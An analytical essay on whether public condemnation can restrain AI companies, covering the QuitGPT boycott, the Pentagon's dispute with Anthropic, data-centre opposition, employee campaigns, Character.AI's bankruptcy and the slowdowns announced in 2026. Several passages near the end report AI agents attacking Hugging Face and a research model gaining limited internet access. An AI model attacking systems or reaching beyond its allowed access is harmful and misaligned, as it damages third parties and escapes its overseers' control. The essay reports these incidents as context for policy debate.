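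The head of a company that sells personal data for AI training called people hypocrites for using AI while worrying about it. This is unfair, because a person can use a product and still want the government to restrict it, as many drivers want limits on pollution. But people who open ChatGPT every morning are not avoiding it as they would a stigmatized product.

OpenAI and Anthropic were together earning revenue at a rate of $100 billion a year by July 2026, according to the writer Benjamin Todd. At that rate, they take in about as much every six days as the highest estimate of what all the landmines that governments have destroyed cost. Early in 2026, Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft planned to invest roughly $650 billion that year, most of it in data centres. At the end of 2025, the seven largest American technology companies, all heavily involved in AI, made up about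 a third of the value of the S&P 500 share index. Anyone with an ordinary American pension fund has therefore been investing in AI, usually without choosing to.

Governments want the technology badly enough to punish a company for withholding it. In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded unrestricted use of Anthropic's Claude models. According to *Pathways to AGI* (2026), it threatened to label the company a supply chain risk if it refused, which would end its federal contracts and stop other government contractors from working with it. Anthropic still refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, two of the uses that campaigners find easiest to condemn. The government shut Anthropic out and OpenAI accepted a Pentagon deal, so the main penalty fell on the company that observed the norm.

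### Prestige

*The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025) compares AI with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons on eight points that affect whether governments can agree to restrain themselves. One is reputation. A government that develops chemical weapons is disgraced, but one that leads in AI gains prestige, and holding back looks like weakness. President Trump's remark about winning superintelligence illustrates this.

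Dasdan asserts this in a few sentences and offers no evidence about what governments or publics admire. It is probably true for now, but how much it matters depends on what a campaign targets. Prestige would hinder a stigma against building the most capable AI much more than one against particular uses. Nuclear weapons also brought France and India prestige, yet a taboo on using them first still developed. Governments can also win admiration for restraint, as Canada and Norway did for leading the campaigns against landmines and cluster munitions, though neither country was giving up a lead in those weapons.

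### The ChatGPT boycott

The best-measured case of public condemnation is QuitGPT, a campaign to boycott ChatGPT that began in January 2026. *Bregman makes a strong case for boycotting Chat GPT*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists the campaign's complaints: OpenAI had a $200 million Pentagon contract, American immigration officers screened people with a tool that ran on ChatGPT, and the company was spending more than $125 million on a political fund that attacks supporters of AI regulation. More than 700,000 people had joined the campaign by the time of the post.

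OpenAI announced its new Pentagon deal on a Friday at the end of February. eWeek's *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge 295% After OpenAI Accepts Pentagon Contract*, which draws on data from the research firm Sensor Tower, reports that US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose by 295% on Saturday from the day before, while downloads fell by 13% that day and by another 5% on Sunday. One-star reviews rose by 775% on Saturday, then doubled on Sunday. Claude rose to the top of Apple's App Store.

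OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then admitted that the company "shouldn't have rushed" the announcement and said he would amend the contract to rule out domestic surveillance of American citizens. This is the clearest sign in any of these cases that condemnation changed an AI company's conduct. No court order or new law required the change, and it addressed the critics' main complaint. Criticism from journalists and OpenAI's own staff, which is also a form of condemnation, may have mattered more than the uninstalls.

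The effect on ChatGPT's use is harder to establish. A jump in uninstalls over one weekend does not show how many people stayed away. Nolan (2026), in *ChatGPT's market share is slipping as Google and rivals close the gap*, reported three weeks before the Pentagon deal that competitors were already taking users from ChatGPT. According to the forum post itself, OpenAI's market share had fallen from 69% to 45% in a year, most of which preceded the boycott. OpenAI had also started to show advertisements, which annoyed people independently of the Pentagon deal.

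The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* (2026) reports that QuitGPT claimed 2.5 million signatures after the deal. By a rough calculation, OpenAI would have lost $600 million a year (2.5 million × $20 × 12) if every signatory had been paying $20 a month and cancelled. But only about one ChatGPT user in twenty was paying in 2025, so if the signatories were typical, the loss would have been closer to $30 million. A boycott of this size could make a small government contract unprofitable, but it could not threaten the company.

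By June ChatGPT had a billion monthly users, so the QuitGPT campaign evidently had not stopped it from growing. The campaign was still active, and Caswell (2026), in *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT*, describes it as a youth-led movement that was getting more attention as OpenAI considered going public. That is a sensible time to press a company, because new investors watch its user numbers closely.

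QuitGPT asked people to change supplier, which according to the forum post would take ten seconds. Boycotting the technology itself requires much more. In *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI*, Marcus (2026) called for one in September 2026, to last until companies can make their systems reliable. He argued that the leading developers were by their own admission doing something "incredibly dangerous without public consent". Nobody has yet measured any effect of his appeal. Readers can return to search engines and other older software, which Marcus considers safe, but these are poor replacements for many tasks.

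### Data centres

Local opponents have blocked some data centres. Data Center Watch, a research project that tracks this opposition, counted $18 billion of American projects blocked and another $46 billion delayed between May 2024 and March 2025. In September 2025 Google withdrew a plan for a data centre in Indianapolis just before a council vote it expected to lose. The following month, Microsoft dropped a site in Caledonia, Wisconsin, after residents objected.

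These campaigns work because companies need planning permission, which a town council can refuse. Most of the residents' complaints would apply equally to a factory, so the campaigns' success is weak evidence that AI is stigmatized. But if the complaints were only about local harms, enough compensation should settle them. TechSpot reports that developers have offered towns large investments, cheap internet access and in one case cash for every household, and that most residents still say no. Some may find the offers too small or distrust the developer. Others seem to think they should not take money to allow the buildings, which is closer to a moral objection.

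Blocking a site may not reduce the total amount of computing. When Microsoft left Caledonia, it said it would look for another site in the same part of Wisconsin. The $18 billion of blocked projects is less than 3% of what the four big companies planned to invest in 2026 alone. Opponents could have more effect if they won in most places where electricity is available, or if a state or the federal government imposed a moratorium like the one Senator Sanders proposed. Until then, they mainly add delay and expense, as opponents of nuclear plants did, but AI companies have far more money to absorb the expense than the builders of those plants had.

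### Workers and recruits

Employees have changed what an AI company does at least once. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for software that picks out objects in drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract and published principles that ruled out weapons. Condemnation was the main cause, since liability and cost played little part. But Palantir and other companies took over the project, and in February 2025 Google removed the ban on weapons from its principles.

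Recruits may also have some influence. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, writes that many people who join the company say they chose it for some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and says that once a few have done so, those companies nearly always take more interest in the practice.

Amodei has an obvious interest in this story, and he names no company or practice that would let anyone check it. The mechanism is believable, though, because the leading developers compete for the same few people. It differs from Miller's proposal that these people leave AI, because Amodei's recruits reward one AI company at the expense of another and the industry keeps their labour.

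There is little sign that condemnation could change what AI companies do. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, wrote publicly that he puts the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years above 10%, and that the company had no plan yet for controlling superintelligence. He added that he believed Anthropic was trying its best. If people can believe this and still think well of their employer, warnings about extinction are not enough to make the job shameful. Devers and colleagues expect stigmatizing labels to spread among people who think alike, but AI researchers may instead agree that it is better for careful people to do the work.

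People who work at AI companies may still want AI development to go more slowly. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that automated AI research could outrun people's ability to understand or control the results, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing that research. They did not accuse their employers of wrongdoing, and explained that competition makes it hard for any company or country to slow down alone.

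### Character.AI

Character.AI has declined further than any other AI company that the public has condemned as strongly. It let people chat with invented characters, and families sued it over the deaths of users who were minors. Investors had once valued the company at more than $1 billion. It announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, and in early December a buyer won its platform at auction for just over $32 million, subject to court approval.

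Stigma was only one of Character.AI's problems. Lawsuits threatened it with damages and legal costs, which a company can face even if the public has never heard of it. Its founders had left for Google in 2024. In late 2025 it stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters, and lost part of its audience as a result. Public anger probably encouraged the lawsuits and made new investors harder to find, but nobody has separated the effects of stigma from those of the other problems, and liability alone might have ruined a company with modest revenue.

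OpenAI is a rough comparison. In August 2025, the parents of sixteen-year-old Adam Raine sued the company over his suicide, and other suits followed. The accusation was much the same, but OpenAI had far more money and a product with many other uses. It introduced parental controls the next month and kept growing. Condemnation that can help destroy a specialized company can therefore lead a general-purpose one only to adjust its product.

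Character.AI is no longer independent, but it says its service will keep running under its buyer, without the accounts and data of people under 18. Adults can use the service as before, so the lasting change is a restriction on selling companionship to children, a narrow target with identifiable victims.

### Where the customers go

In most of these cases, another company supplied what the condemned company gave up. ChatGPT users moved to Claude, the Pentagon replaced Claude with OpenAI's models, and Palantir took Google's place in Project Maven. Whether this counts as failure depends on what the campaigners wanted. A campaigner who objected to domestic surveillance could reasonably be pleased that users moved to Claude, but one who objects to frontier AI gained nothing, because Anthropic's models are also at the frontier.

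Customers can also turn to Chinese models whose weights anyone may download. American officials have warned about Chinese AI since early 2025. On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two U.S. House committees reported that American companies, including Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, were adopting these models anyway because they are cheap, easy to customize and good enough. They called this a security risk and recommended barring the models from federal contract work.

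This suggests that businesses will tolerate considerable official disapproval to save money, though it is an imperfect test because a security warning is not the same as moral condemnation. Once a company has downloaded a model, campaigners can no longer shame a supplier into withdrawing it. Miller's points of pressure apply to training a new frontier model, but most of them don't apply to running an existing one.

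Miller argues that few organizations could train a frontier model because it takes huge resources. Dasdan thinks barriers to entry are low and falling, and cites the Chinese company DeepSeek, which in early 2025 came close to the best American models with much less computing. Both have a point, because catching up takes far fewer resources than leading. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A stigma that slowed every American developer by a year could erase that lead, while one that slowed a single developer would mostly benefit its American rivals.

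Dasdan describes AI development as a game in which each company does better by speeding up, whatever the others do, although all would be safer if everyone slowed down. Condemnation could change this only if it made speeding up lose a company more money than it brings in. Suppose delaying a model would lose a company 5% of its $50 billion yearly revenue, or $2.5 billion. For a threatened boycott to outweigh that loss, more than ten million customers paying $20 a month would have to be ready to leave for a year if the company didn't delay. They would also have to boycott any rivals that sped up, or those rivals would gain the customers.

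### Did condemnation cause the delays of 2026?

Dasdan wrote at the end of 2025 that voluntary pauses "fail to materialize". AI companies announced several within a year, and outside pressure may have been a cause.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| July | 1,171 employees asked for ways to slow AI development | AI research may soon be automatic |
| 9 September | Marcus called for a boycott of generative AI | Companies have no serious plan for the risks |
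| 12 September | The four biggest AI developers endorsed a slower pace | Amodei cited faster progress and the attack on Hugging Face |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models | A research model had gained limited internet access |
| 30 November | Anthropic announced a delay of at least six weeks in training its next model | Better security and alignment |

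*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four developers made their announcements within nine hours on a Saturday. The announcements did not all mean the same thing. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) found that some technology leaders resented the suggestion that their companies could not ensure safety on their own.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) explains why he changed his mind. AI had been improving much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. OpenAI's agents had also attacked Hugging Face, and he feared that a more capable swarm of agents could do catastrophic damage within 6 to 12 months. He mentions public criticism mostly as something Anthropic had put up with for warning about AI. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces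 his passage on the November delay, in which he says that no incident prompted it and that Anthropic wanted a higher standard of safety.

Executives do not always state their real reasons, and few would admit to giving in to a campaign. Anthropic and OpenAI were also preparing to sell shares to the public, and a reputation for recklessness could have cost them money. But the timing gives little support to the idea that customers forced the September announcements. Marcus published his appeal only three days earlier, and the industry's revenue was growing quickly.

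Pressure from employees is easier to trace. In his September essay, Amodei took the phrase "pacing the frontier" from the employees' July statement, which one of his co-founders had signed, and linked to it. This shows that he knew what his staff wanted, though he may have agreed with them already. But the employees were asking for help with a shared problem, which is very different from the shame and ostracism that Miller describes.

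Hornstein reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers* that the companies' promises to slow down alerted many people outside Silicon Valley and Washington to the risks of AI. Some of the campaigners' new support may therefore have come from promises made by the executives they condemn. So far, no published evidence shows that public condemnation caused any of the delays. The companies mentioned an accident and the speed of progress when explaining them.

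The delays were also small compared with what most campaigners want. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race, but he considers stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) welcomes Amodei's essay as a step in the right direction and argues for pausing AI research as soon as possible while seeking an international agreement. Forecasters at his organization, the AI Futures Project, estimated that Anthropic's delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by two or three days.
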